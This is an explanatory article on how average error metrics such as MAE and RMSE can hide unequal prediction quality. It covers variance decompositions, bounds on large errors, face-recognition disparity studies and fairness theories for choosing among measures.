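# How average error hides unequal prediction quality, and how measuring the spread of error reveals it

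## How an average error can hide poor predictions

A predictive model is a rule, usually a computer program, that takes some facts about a case and returns a guess at another, such as tomorrow's temperature in a town, the price of a house, or whether a borrower will repay. Developers train the model by fitting it to cases whose answers they already know. To test it, they compare its predictions with the known answers for other cases, called the test set, which they held back from training. Each case on which they score a prediction is called a sample, and it may be a person, a photograph, or one place on one day.

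The error on a sample is the prediction minus the true value. If a model forecasts 17 degrees and the actual temperature is 20, the error is −3, and the absolute error, which drops the sign, is 3. A loss is the penalty the developer assigns to one prediction. Common choices are the absolute error and the squared error. When a prediction can only be right or wrong, a common loss is 0 for right and 1 for wrong. Under squared loss, a single error of 10 adds as much to the total as a hundred errors of 1.

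A test set yields as many losses as it has samples, and developers usually report the average. For numerical predictions two averages dominate. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error. For errors e₁ to eₙ on n samples:

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

RMSE = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n)

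The mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE) are both in the units of the prediction, such as degrees. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) points out that the RMSE is never smaller than the MAE. The two are equal only when every error has the same size.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose a weather service tests two models on ten regions for ten days, which makes 100 samples. Model A is wrong by 2 degrees every time. Model B is wrong by 1 degree on ninety samples and by 11 degrees on the other ten. Model B's absolute errors add up to 90 × 1 + 10 × 11 = 200, so its MAE is 2 degrees, the same as model A's.

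| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute errors | 2 on all 100 samples | 1 on 90 samples, 11 on 10 |
| MAE | 2 | 2 |
| Per-sample error variance | 0 | 9 |
| RMSE | 2 | 3.61 |

A service that ranks models by MAE would rate the two equally, but the difference is large for people affected by the ten bad predictions. If a forecast of 8 degrees is 11 degrees too high, the temperature that night is actually −3, and a grower who trusted the forecast could lose a crop.

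The per-sample error variance measures this difference. It is the average squared distance of each sample's loss from the mean loss. With absolute error as the loss, ninety of model B's losses are 1 degree below the mean of 2 degrees and ten are 9 degrees above it, so the variance is (90 × 1 + 10 × 81) / 100 = 9. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 3 degrees. Model A has the same loss on every sample, so its variance is 0.

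The variance depends on the loss. Under squared loss, model B's penalties are 1 and 121, and their variance is 1,296. Checking for unequal quality also means taking the absolute value of each error before computing the variance. If model A were 2 degrees too warm on half the samples and 2 degrees too cold on the rest, its signed errors would have a variance of 4, although every forecast would be equally far off.

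### Reading the spread from MAE and RMSE

Anyone who has both averages can recover this variance without seeing a single sample. The variance of any set of numbers equals the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. Apply this to the absolute errors. Squaring removes the sign, so the mean of their squares is the mean squared error, which is RMSE². Their mean is the MAE. Therefore

variance of the absolute error = RMSE² − MAE², or RMSE² = MAE² + variance of the absolute error.

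For model B, the mean squared error is (90 × 1 + 10 × 121) / 100 = 13, which equals the square of the average error (4) plus the variance of the errors (9). This equality is exact only when the variance is calculated by dividing by n. Software that divides by n − 1 gives a variance of 9.09, so the sum becomes 13.09.

Brassington (2017), in *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, stated the identity for ocean forecasts and suggested plotting it with the MAE on one axis and the standard deviation of the absolute error on the other. By Pythagoras, a model's distance from the origin is then its RMSE. Model A is at (2, 0) and model B is at (2, 3).

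Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, called the RMSE an inappropriate measure of average error. Chai and Draxler (2014), in *RMSE or MAE*, recount that Willmott and Matsuura built hypothetical sets of four errors that all had an MAE of 2.0, while the RMSE ranged from 2.0, for four errors of 2, to 4.0, for three perfect predictions and one error of 8. Willmott and Matsuura objected that the RMSE mixes the average size of the errors with their variability. That is a fair objection to using the RMSE as an average, but it is also why the RMSE is useful alongside the MAE. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, considers neither measure inherently better and describes presenting both as standard practice. When a paper reports both, readers can subtract the squared MAE from the squared RMSE to get the variance of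 the absolute errors, though few will do so.

Errors vary in size even when a model predicts equally well in every region. Brassington showed that if a model has no systematic bias and its errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the MAE is about 0.80 times the RMSE. With an MAE of 2, the RMSE is then about 2.5 and the variance about 2.3, even if the same bell curve describes the errors in every region. A variance above zero is therefore not evidence that a model consistently predicts poorly for anyone. The ratio of RMSE to MAE, about 1.25 in this case, is a rough guide to whether large errors are more common than a single bell curve would produce. Model B's ratio is 1.80. Chai and Draxler cite a comparison of modelled nitrogen dioxide with satellite observations in which the ratio ranged from 1.63 to 2.29.

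### How many large errors the averages permit

An MAE of 2 limits how many samples can have large errors. If a share p of the samples has an absolute error of at least t, those samples alone contribute at least p × t to the mean. The other samples cannot reduce that contribution, because absolute errors are never negative. Hence p is at most MAE / t, which is Markov's bound. For errors of 11 or more, the bound is 2/11, or about 18%. In a set of 100 samples, 18 could have errors of 11, because those errors add up to 198 and leave a total absolute error of 2 for the other 82.

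The variance tightens the limit through Cantelli's bound. Let v be the variance and k the distance of the threshold above the mean. Take each sample's distance from the mean error, add some constant c that is zero or more, and square the result. Because the distances average to zero, the squares average v + c². Every sample with an error of at least MAE + k contributes at least (k + c)² to that average, so p cannot exceed (v + c²) / (k + c)². The inequality holds for any such c, and c = v / k makes it tightest:

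p ≤ v / (v + k²)

For model B, the variance v is 9, and an error of 11 is 9 above the mean, so at most 9 / (9 + 81), or 10%, of the errors can be 11 or more. Exactly 10% of model B's errors are that large, which is the highest share possible with an MAE of 2 and a variance of 9.

| Absolute error of at least | Limit from the mean alone (Markov) | Limit from mean and variance (Cantelli) | Model B |
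|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| 11 | 18% | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 10% | 2.7% | 0% |

Both limits hold, so the smaller one is more informative. With these figures, Markov's limit is smaller for thresholds below 6.5, and Cantelli's is smaller above that. Knowing the variance therefore helps most with the rare, very large errors, which is where it is most important.

A set of forecasts can include a very large error even when its mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE) are close. In EUMeTrain's *Mean Absolute Error (MAE) and Root Mean Squared Error (RMSE)*, a training exercise for weather forecasters, the trainee interprets an MAE of 1.5 degrees and an RMSE of 2.5, and the feedback describes the gap as too small to indicate very large errors. The variance of the absolute errors is 6.25 − 2.25 = 4, so Cantelli's bound allows one forecast in ten to miss by 7.5 degrees,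 five times the average. A set of ten forecasts has these two scores if one misses by 7.5 degrees and the other nine miss by about 0.83.

### Three meanings of variance

Model B's per-sample error variance is 9 regardless of where its ten bad samples lie. They might all belong to one region, which then gets a forecast 11 degrees off every day, or each region might have one, each on a different day. Most people would call only the first arrangement unfair to a region.

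The between-group variance, which is the variance of the group errors, distinguishes the two cases. A group is any subset of samples being compared with others, here a region, and its group error is its average loss. If one region has all the bad samples, its group error is 11 and the other nine have group errors of 1, so the between-group variance is 9. If each region has one bad day, every group error is 2 and the between-group variance is 0. All the spread is then within the regions, because the per-sample variance is always the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part.

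Statistics textbooks more often use "variance", as in "bias–variance trade-off", to mean how much a prediction changes when the model is retrained on other data from the same source. This is the retraining variance. If two training runs give forecasts of 14 and 18 degrees for the same place and day, the variance of those forecasts is 4. Retraining variance measures the instability of the training procedure, and it can be high or low whatever the spread of errors over samples. A model that always predicts 15 degrees has no retraining variance, but its errors change with the weather. Conversely, a model might be 2 degrees too warm everywhere after one run and 2 degrees too cold everywhere after the next. Its retraining variance is 4, while the per-sample variance of its absolute error is 0 after each run.

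### Why a small group barely moves the average

When the bad samples do belong to one group, their effect on the average depends on the group's size. The overall error is the sum of the group errors, each multiplied by that group's share of the samples. In the weather example, the region with poor predictions supplies a tenth of the samples, so raising its error from 1 to 11 raises the MAE from 1 to 2. If the region supplied only 10 of 1,000 samples, the same increase would raise the MAE from 1 to 1.1. The model would then still have a lower MAE than one that is wrong by 1.2 everywhere.

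Most training procedures adjust a model's internal numbers to minimize the average loss on the training data, so each group influences training in proportion to its number of samples. For example, an adjustment might lower the loss by 0.1 for 96% of the samples and raise it by 2 for the remaining 4%. The average loss would change by −0.096 + 0.08 = −0.016, so the adjustment would count as an improvement.

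The effect can be seen in a simple model that must predict the same number for every sample. Ninety training samples have a true value of 10 and ten have a true value of 20. The mean, 11, minimises the average squared loss and leaves an error of 1 for the majority and 9 for the minority. Minimising the average absolute loss is even worse for the minority, because the model then predicts the median, 10, which leaves an error of 10 for the minority and none for the majority.

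The groups conflict in this case because the model can predict only one number. If the inputs separated the two groups and the model were flexible enough to use them, it could predict 10 for one and 20 for the other, with no error for either. In training, a group's small share of the data therefore does harm mainly when the model is too limited to fit all the groups well. Some groups are also harder to predict than others, however many samples they supply.

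### Gender Shades and later face-recognition tests

The best-known demonstration on commercial products is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses from a photograph whether a person is female or male. They judged that existing sets of test photographs contained too few darker-skinned people, especially women. So they assembled a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and sorted the faces by gender and by a six-point scale of skin type that dermatologists use.

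| Error rate | All | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the test set but between 61.0% and 72.4% of the errors. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits, where image quality was comparable across skin types. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. They concluded that image quality did not fully account for the gap. They did not attribute all of it to skin colour either, because darker skin may go along with facial geometry or styles of gender presentation that were rare in the training data.

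The composition of the test set had a large effect on the overall error rates. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark from 2015, only 4.4% of the subjects were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If each group kept its error rate from the table but made up the same share of the test set as in IJB-A, Microsoft's overall error would fall from 6.3% to about 2.2%, and IBM's from 12.1% to about 5.1%.

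Comparing MAE with RMSE would not have exposed the problem here. When the loss is 0 or 1, squaring it changes nothing, so the mean squared error equals the error rate p, and the variance is p − p². Microsoft's 6.3% error rate gives a variance of 0.059 whether most of the errors fall on darker-skinned women or are spread equally across groups. For right-or-wrong predictions, only a breakdown by group can reveal this difference.

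These products were from 2017, but official tests have continued to find gaps in a related task, face recognition, in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported in 2019 that rates of false positives, matches between two different people, often varied between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. Singal reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) that differences remain in the latest round of tests.

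The gap varies widely. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives one example in which the false-positive rate for East Asian women is about 200 times that for European women, and another in which it is no more than 3 times. These multiples depend partly on the database that the program searches, because more entries from a group mean more chances of a false match within that group. NIST's database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so the figures do not carry over to other databases.

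The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the program British police use to search the Police National Database. In tests with photographs of 401 volunteers, the program ranked the correct person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. When the laboratory searched for people who were not in the database, 2.7% of searches returned a false match at a similarity threshold of 0.8. The rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.04% for White subjects. Raising the threshold to 0.85 cut the overall rate to 0.2% and left differences between groups too small to be statistically significant, but caused the program to miss more correct matches. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) acknowledges that, at the setting police used, the program was more likely to wrongly include some groups in its results in certain circumstances, and says the department has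 bought a replacement.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which compares programs that match one photograph against another, closely resembles the case of models A and B. The testers set each program's threshold so that its overall rate of false matches is 0.00003, so all the programs have the same average on that measure. The table then gives the lowest and highest rates for any demographic group, their ratio, and several other summaries of the spread.

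## Choosing a measure of how unevenly error is spread

Any summary of the spread, including those in NIST's table, depends on how the analyst chooses to count each error, and that choice alone can change which group appears worst served.

### Signed, absolute, squared or relative error

A signed error records whether a prediction was too high or too low, so errors in opposite directions cancel when averaged. If forecasts for a region are 5 degrees too warm on half the days and 5 degrees too cold on the others, the mean signed error is 0, though every forecast was poor. The mean signed error for each group is still useful because it shows whether the model tends to predict too high or too low for that group. Suppose a tax office values houses 10% too high in one district and 10% too low in another. The average size of the error is the same in both, but only owners in the overvalued district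 pay too much tax.

Absolute errors cannot cancel out, but they don't show whether a prediction was too high or too low. They suit cases where harm grows in proportion to the size of the miss. Squared errors give large misses extra weight, so they suit cases where one big miss does more damage than many small ones, as with a flood forecast. The two measures can disagree about which group is worse off. If a forecast misses by 3 degrees every day in one region, and by 1 degree on nine days and 11 degrees on the tenth in another, the first region has the higher mean absolute error (3 against 2) but the lower mean squared error (9 against 13).

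A relative error is the error divided by the true value. If valuations are typically off by £20,000 on houses worth £100,000 and by £50,000 on houses worth £1 million, the error in pounds is smaller for owners of the cheaper houses, but their relative error is larger, at 20% against 5%. Relative error suits prices and incomes, where an error of the same size matters more to someone with less money. Property assessors use a measure of this kind, the coefficient of dispersion.

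Relative error is unreliable when the true value is near zero. If the true temperature is 0.1 degrees Celsius and the forecast is 1.1, the relative error is 1,000%. The same forecast in Fahrenheit has a relative error of 5.6%, because the zero of each scale is arbitrary. Even with a quantity that has a real zero, such as rainfall, one nearly dry day can dominate a region's average relative error. Dividing the region's total absolute error by its total rainfall avoids most of this problem, though wet days then count for more.

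When a prediction can only be right or wrong, the corresponding choice is which mistakes to count. Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, point out that refusing a loan to someone who would repay may do more harm than lending to someone who defaults. They therefore compare errors only among people with the same true outcome. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, call a feature used to group people like this a "claim differentiator", because it marks who has an equal claim to a good result.

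### The measures and their formulas

Let ℓᵢ be the loss on sample i, n the number of samples and L the average loss. Group j contains a fraction pⱼ of the samples and has group error Lⱼ. Σ sums over samples for i and over groups for j. The last two columns apply each measure to model B from the weather example, which is off by 1 degree on ninety samples and by 11 degrees on ten. In one column, all ten large errors are in a single region, and in the other, each of the ten regions has one.

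| Measure | Formula | All in one region | One per region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-sample error variance | V = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)² / n | 9 | 9 |
| Between-group variance | Σ pⱼ (Lⱼ − L)² | 9 | 0 |
| Worst-group error | highest Lⱼ | 11 | 2 |
| Largest gap | highest Lⱼ − lowest Lⱼ | 10 | 0 |
| Ratio of group errors | highest Lⱼ / lowest Lⱼ | 11 | 1 |
| Upper quantile (95th percentile) | smallest value that at least 95% of losses do not exceed | 11 | 11 |
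| Mean of the worst tail (worst 10%) | average of the largest 10% of losses | 11 | 11 |
| Generalized entropy index (α = 2) | V / (2L²) | 1.125 | 1.125 |

Only the measures built from group errors differ between the two columns. Randomly shuffling the losses among the regions would not change the other measures.

The upper quantile depends heavily on the chosen level. Model B's 95th percentile is 11 degrees, but its 90th is 1, because exactly ninety of the errors are 1 degree. The 95th percentile also would not change if the largest error were 50 degrees instead of 11, but the mean of the worst tail would rise. In finance, this mean is called conditional value at risk. *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) places it between the ordinary average and the worst case. For model B, it is 11 degrees over the worst tenth of samples, 6 over the worst fifth and 2,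 the plain average, over all of them. An analyst with many groups can also apply it to the group errors to avoid judging a model by one group alone.

The largest gap and the ratio use only two groups, even when there are many. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, also average the gaps over all pairs of groups, but they warn that one group with very poor predictions barely changes this average. If one of ten regions has an error of 11 degrees and the rest have an error of 1, nine of the 45 pairs differ by 10 degrees, so the average gap is 2 degrees. With one such region among a hundred, the average gap is 0.2 degrees. Wastvedt and colleagues therefore report the largest gap alongside the average. They also report the variance of the gaps, which helps to distinguish one outlying group from groups that all differ.

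With only two groups, the between-group variance adds little information beyond the gap between their errors. If the groups have shares p and 1 − p and their errors differ by d, the variance equals p(1 − p)d². It becomes useful when there are too many groups to compare by eye. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) surveyed research and software for summaries of how error varies across groups. It found gaps, ratios, average deviations and entropy indices, but no use of the variance, although Khani and colleagues had proposed it in 2019 as "coarse loss variance". All these summaries tend to overstate the spread when groups are small.

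Variance is also easier to optimize than a maximum when training a model. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, study how a model's rate of positive predictions shifts when the mix of groups changes. They replace the largest possible shift with a variance because an average is smoother.

### The generalized entropy index

Economists have long measured how unequally people share income. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, carried one family of their indices over to predictions. Each person i receives a benefit bᵢ from the model, with average μ, and for any constant α other than 0 or 1

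GE(α) = Σ [(bᵢ / μ)^α − 1] / (n α (α − 1))

When α = 2, the index is half the squared coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The sum divided by n is the mean of the squared benefits divided by μ², minus 1, which equals the variance divided by μ², and the index is half of that.

In one example, a person gets a benefit of 2 for a favourable decision they did not deserve, 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a refusal they did not deserve. Two programs each make decisions about ten people. The first gives two people a benefit of 2, two people 0 and six people 1, so the index is 0.2. The second gives three people 2, three people 0 and four people 1, so the index is 0.3.

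The index is zero when everyone benefits equally. It falls when some benefit moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one, provided the transfer does not reverse their order. It stays the same if everyone's benefit doubles. The index also splits exactly into a between-group and a within-group part, which is not true of the better-known Gini coefficient. The benefits must be zero or positive, which rules out signed errors, and at least one must be above zero.

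A less obvious weakness of an index that divides by the mean is that its result depends on whether the analyst counts successes or failures. Speicher and colleagues imagine two models that can wrongly flag people, 70% of whom belong to one group and 30% to another.

| | Wrongly flagged, larger group | Wrongly flagged, smaller group | Index on people spared | Index on people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
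| Model 1 | 80% | 60% | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| Model 2 | 60% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.010 |

Speicher and colleagues count being spared an error as the benefit, and by that measure model 1 is more unequal. The last column applies the same formula to the errors themselves, and the order reverses. The between-group variance is 0.0084 in all four calculations, and only the mean in the denominator changes. Ratios also depend on whether we count errors or correct predictions. Error rates of 1% and 2% differ by a factor of 2, while the matching accuracies, 99% and 98%, differ by a factor of 1.01, although the gap is one percentage point in both cases.

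### Splitting the variance between and within groups

The per-sample variance splits into two parts because a sample's distance from the overall average has two steps. For a sample i in group j,

ℓᵢ − L = (ℓᵢ − Lⱼ) + (Lⱼ − L)

The first bracket is the sample's distance from its group's average, and the second is the group's distance from the overall average. Squaring both sides gives

(ℓᵢ − L)² = (ℓᵢ − Lⱼ)² + 2(ℓᵢ − Lⱼ)(Lⱼ − L) + (Lⱼ − L)²

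Now add this up over the samples in group j. The factor (Lⱼ − L) is the same for all of them, and the distances (ℓᵢ − Lⱼ) add up to zero because Lⱼ is their group's average. So the middle term vanishes. Adding up over the groups and dividing by n leaves the law of total variance, where Vⱼ is the variance of the loss inside group j:

V = Σ pⱼ Vⱼ + Σ pⱼ (Lⱼ − L)²

The first sum is the average within-group variance and the second is the between-group variance. Model B's total is 9 wherever its large errors fall. If they all fall in one region, the between-region variance is 9 and the within-region variance is 0. If each region has one large error, the within-region variance is 9 and the between-region variance is 0.

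We can also group the same samples by day. If a storm makes the forecasts for all ten regions bad on the same day, the regions have equal average error over the ten days, but error is higher on the day of the storm than on the other days.

| Where the ten large errors fall | Between regions | Within regions | Between days | Within days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One region, every day | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
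| Every region, the same day | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Each region on a different day | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The last row has no spread between regions or between days, but the errors might still follow a pattern. For instance, they could all fall where a weather front was passing, which a division by region or by day would miss. Khani and colleagues give an example in which people differ in colour, height and whether they wear a hat. The model is wrong for everyone with a hat and right for everyone else. Hats are equally common among all combinations of colour and height, so the between-group variance over those two traits is 0.

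Real errors rarely follow such a regular pattern. If five of the large errors fall in one region and five other regions have one each, the average error is 6 in one region, 2 in five and 1 in four. The between-region variance is then (16 + 0 + 4) / 10 = 2, or 22% of the total variance.

Differences between groups can make up a small share of the total variation even when the gap between their averages is large. If two equally large groups have average errors of 2 and 3 degrees, and the standard deviation within each is 3, the between-group variance is 0.25 out of 9.25. That is under 3%, although one group's average error is 50% larger than the other's. Lifespans show the same pattern. *The contribution of educational inequalities to lifespan variation* (van Raalte, Kunst and colleagues, 2012) splits the variation in age at death in 11 European countries, using an entropy index related to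 the one above. Among Czech men who reached 35, the most educated lived 16.5 years longer on average than the least educated, but differences between education groups made up only 10.9% of the total variation. Among Swedish men the gap was 4.8 years and the share 1.7%. The shares are small because lifespans also vary a great deal among people with the same schooling, but few people would call a gap of 16.5 years minor for that reason.

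The share also rises as the groups become finer. Speicher and colleagues prove that splitting groups further, for example from race alone to race and sex together, never lowers the between-group part. Once every person forms a separate group, it equals the total. So a share of 30% over forty groups, compared with 20% over four, does not show that the division into forty matters more.

The decomposition gives the per-sample variance one real use as a fairness check. The between-group part cannot exceed the total, whatever the groups. Compare a group that has a share p of the samples with everyone else, and let d be its distance from the overall average. The rest must lie p × d / (1 − p) on the other side of the average. The between-group variance is then p × d² / (1 − p), and so

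d ≤ √(V (1 − p) / p)

With a variance of 9, no group containing half the samples can have an average error more than 3 degrees from the overall average, and no group containing a tenth can be more than 9 degrees from it. This is true even of groups defined by traits that nobody recorded. But for a group with 1% of the samples, the limit is about 30 degrees, so a low variance gives small groups little protection. Khani and colleagues use a slightly looser limit, √(V / p).

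### Where variance misleads

A model that misses by 10 degrees on every sample has an error variance of 0, the same as model A, which always misses by 2 degrees. Variance therefore doesn't show how accurate a model is, and reporting it without the average error is nearly useless.

Between-group variance also rises when a group does unusually well. Suppose all ten regions have an error of 2 and a new weather station cuts one region's error to 0. The variance rises from 0 to 0.36, though nobody is worse off. It would also be 0.36 if that region's error had risen to 4. The largest gap between regions is 2 in both cases, but the worst-group error stays at 2 after the improvement and rises to 4 after the decline. To get a similar measure that responds only to harm, an analyst can fix a tolerable error in advance and average the squared excess above it.

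The variance also does not depend on who has the large errors. Economists call this property anonymity and want it in an income index, since a fair measure should not favour particular people. It is a drawback when checking a model, because if a rich district and a poor one of the same size swapped their group errors, the per-sample variance, the between-group variance, the gap and the ratio would all stay the same.

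The variance and standard deviation also depend on the units of the errors. Converting model B's errors from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies each error and the standard deviation by 1.8, and the variance by 3.24. The standard deviation rises from 3 to 5.4 and the variance from 9 to 29.2, though the standard deviation is at least in the units of the forecast. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean error gives the coefficient of variation, which is 1.5 on either scale and can therefore be used to compare errors in, say, temperature and rainfall forecasts.

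Such relative measures can show inequality in error growing when absolute measures show it shrinking. If one region's error falls from 4 to 1 and another's from 8 to 3, the gap shrinks from 4 to 2 while the ratio grows from 2 to 3. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* explains that the same conflict arises in health research when a disease declines in all groups and the healthiest group's rate falls by a larger proportion but a smaller amount than the other groups' rates.

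A few extreme errors can dominate the per-sample variance. If a faulty sensor changes one of model B's 100 errors from 11 to 101, the variance rises from 9 to 105. The mean absolute error rises only from 2 to 2.9, the average of the worst tenth rises from 11 to 20, and the 95th percentile stays at 11. This sensitivity is a fault when the extreme value is a sensor error, but it is useful when the forecast really missed by 101 units.

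The last difficulty is how to weight groups of different sizes. *Summary Measures of Health Inequality* (Schlotheuber and Hosseinpoor, 2022), a review by two World Health Organization (WHO) staff, weights each group by its share of the population, as the formula above does. Lum and colleagues weight all groups equally. Suppose 1% of people have an error of 11 and the other 99% have an error of 1. The variance is 0.99 with population weights and 25 with equal weights. Only the population-weighted version fits the law of total variance, but a small group's large error barely affects it, much as with the overall average.

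### Is unequal accuracy unfair in itself?

Which measure to use depends partly on what is wrong with unequal error, and philosophers disagree about that. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) argues for equality, on the grounds that an unequal distribution needs a justification and it is hard to think of any trait that would entitle one person to fewer prediction errors than another. If no trait does, errors should be equal across all groups, including groups whose members are responsible for the trait they share. Extended from groups to individuals, this argument favours measures of spread over all individuals.

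The argument treats accuracy as a fixed quantity, so that more for one person means less for another. Sometimes that is right, as with a model that can predict only one number for two different groups. But often a model could serve one group better without serving the others any worse, and a demand for equality alone gives no reason to welcome that improvement. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object that most fairness research has adopted strict equality by default, simply because gaps are easy to measure. A developer can close a gap by making predictions worse for the better-served group without helping anyone, which is known as levelling down, and a report that gives only the gap would not reveal this.

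Other theories of justice look at how badly off people are instead of how far apart they are. Baumann and colleagues give formulas for several, which they state in terms of benefit. In terms of error:

- Equality asks for equal group errors.
- Maximin, which the philosopher John Rawls made famous, asks for the lowest possible worst-group error.
- Prioritarianism asks for the lowest value of k × (error of the worse-off group) + (error of the better-off group), with k greater than 1.
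- Sufficientarianism asks that no group's error exceed a fixed limit, and tolerates any inequality below it.

These can lead to different choices. Suppose two equally large groups and three candidate models:

| | Error, group 1 | Error, group 2 | Average | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Model Q | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Model R | 1 | 4.5 | 2.75 | 3.5 |

Strict equality selects P, which is the worst choice for both groups. Maximin selects Q. A prioritarian prefers R if k is below 2 and Q if it is above 2. A sufficientarian accepts Q or R if the limit is 4.5 degrees, but only Q if it is 4. Few egalitarians would pick P, since most also value welfare, as Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge. But someone who ranks models only by variance or only by the largest gap will pick it.

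Mittelstadt and colleagues favour minimum standards that every group must reach. Machine-learning researchers call one version of this bounded group loss, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as a way to guarantee each group some minimum performance. Requiring a minimum is the easiest of these positions to explain to the people affected, but somebody has to defend the limit, since every model will pass if it is too loose and none will if it is too strict.

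Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that unequal accuracy can be morally wrong even before anyone acts on a prediction, provided that the group the model serves badly is already at a systematic disadvantage in society and the poor performance is avoidable. On their principle, a model is just only if improving it for disadvantaged groups would disproportionately burden advantaged groups. They reason that cameras, surveys and medical research have long worked better for the better-off, and that a model that continues this pattern helps keep the disadvantage in place. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) concludes from this that the same gap in error rates can matter more in a society with a worse background of injustice.

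Lazar and Stone respond to the philosopher Brian Hedden, who argues from idealized cases in which an unequal error rate seems harmless. They reply that those cases leave out the stakes and history that make real gaps objectionable. But on their own account, a gap with an innocent statistical cause is a lesser injustice or none. So even people who think unequal accuracy is wrong in itself need to know who has the larger errors and why, as well as how unevenly error is spread.

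The people for whom a model does worst may have nothing else in common, so a critic can reasonably say that the per-sample variance of error measures unreliability rather than unfairness.

Health researchers had the same argument after the WHO sought to measure inequality across individuals in its *World Health Report 2000*. *Utility and limitations of measures of health inequities* recounts that Murray and colleagues defended this approach as a basis for comparing countries, and Braveman and colleagues replied that inequity is a moral idea about differences between social groups. The two approaches had already produced opposite findings in Britain. The Black report found that differences in mortality between social classes in England and Wales grew from 1955 to 1972, but Le Grand and Rabin found that inequality fell over the same period when measured by variation in individual lifespans.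 The disagreement is partly about vocabulary. *Social justice, epidemiology and health inequalities* notes that economists use "inequality" for the total variance among individuals, while public-health researchers use it for differences between social groups.

The critics are mostly right about prediction error as well. If each region has one bad forecast on a different day, the service is unreliable, but every region fares about the same over a season. A region with a bad forecast every day is served worse than the others. However, bad luck cannot even out when a person faces a prediction only once, as with a decision on bail, and a model with high per-sample variance exposes people to more of it.

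Groups can also have the same average error but differ in how reliable their predictions are. One region's forecast might always miss by 2 degrees, while another's misses by 1 degree on nine days and by 11 on the tenth. The WHO report raised the possibility of such differences in health, and van Raalte and colleagues found them: less educated people died younger on average, and their lifespans were less predictable. A single figure for within-group variance hides these differences by averaging across groups, so the variance, or the mean of the worst tail, is worth computing for each group separately.

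### Which measures to report

| Question | Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model lean one way for a group? | Mean signed error of each group | The size of errors that cancel |
| How badly does the worst-served group fare? | Worst-group error | All other groups |
| How far apart are the groups? | Largest gap, with the ratio | Groups in the middle, and overall quality |
| How much do many groups differ? | Between-group standard deviation | Which groups do badly |
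| How erratic are the predictions? | Per-sample variance or standard deviation | Whether the same people always lose |
| How bad are the worst predictions? | Mean of the worst tail | Who receives them |
| How unequal are errors on different scales? | Coefficient of variation or entropy index | Overall quality |

Schlotheuber and Hosseinpoor recommend publishing both absolute and relative measures with the figures for each group, and preferring simple measures when complex ones lead to the same conclusion. For numerical predictions, the smallest set worth reporting is the overall MAE and RMSE, plus a table of each group's error, mean signed error and number of samples. Readers can then get the worst-group error, the gap and the ratio from the table, and calculate the variance of the absolute error across samples from the overall MAE and RMSE. For yes-or-no predictions, the table should give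 the rate of each kind of mistake in each group.

Whoever runs the check should choose the main measure before seeing the results. *When the technical is also normative*, a paper on indices of health inequality, warns that analysts may present the index that suits their conclusion, because different indices support different conclusions.

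## Dividing the test samples by people, place and time

The choice of groups matters at least as much as the choice of measure, because a table of group errors can only show differences between the groups in it. In the weather example, the storm spoiled every region's forecast at once, so only dividing the samples by day revealed its effect.

### Choosing the groups

A good way to start choosing groups is to ask whom a bad prediction would hurt. A late flood warning does the most harm to households on low ground and people who need a long time to leave, so an analyst would compare errors by elevation and by residents' age or mobility. Groups chosen this way often include some that no law protects, such as people who live far from a weather station.

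Discrimination law in many countries names other traits that can define groups, such as sex, ethnicity and disability. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. Their instructions for use must state, when appropriate, how the system performs for the specific people or groups it is meant for. The article doesn't list the groups or set a maximum gap in performance between them, so the provider still has to make those choices.

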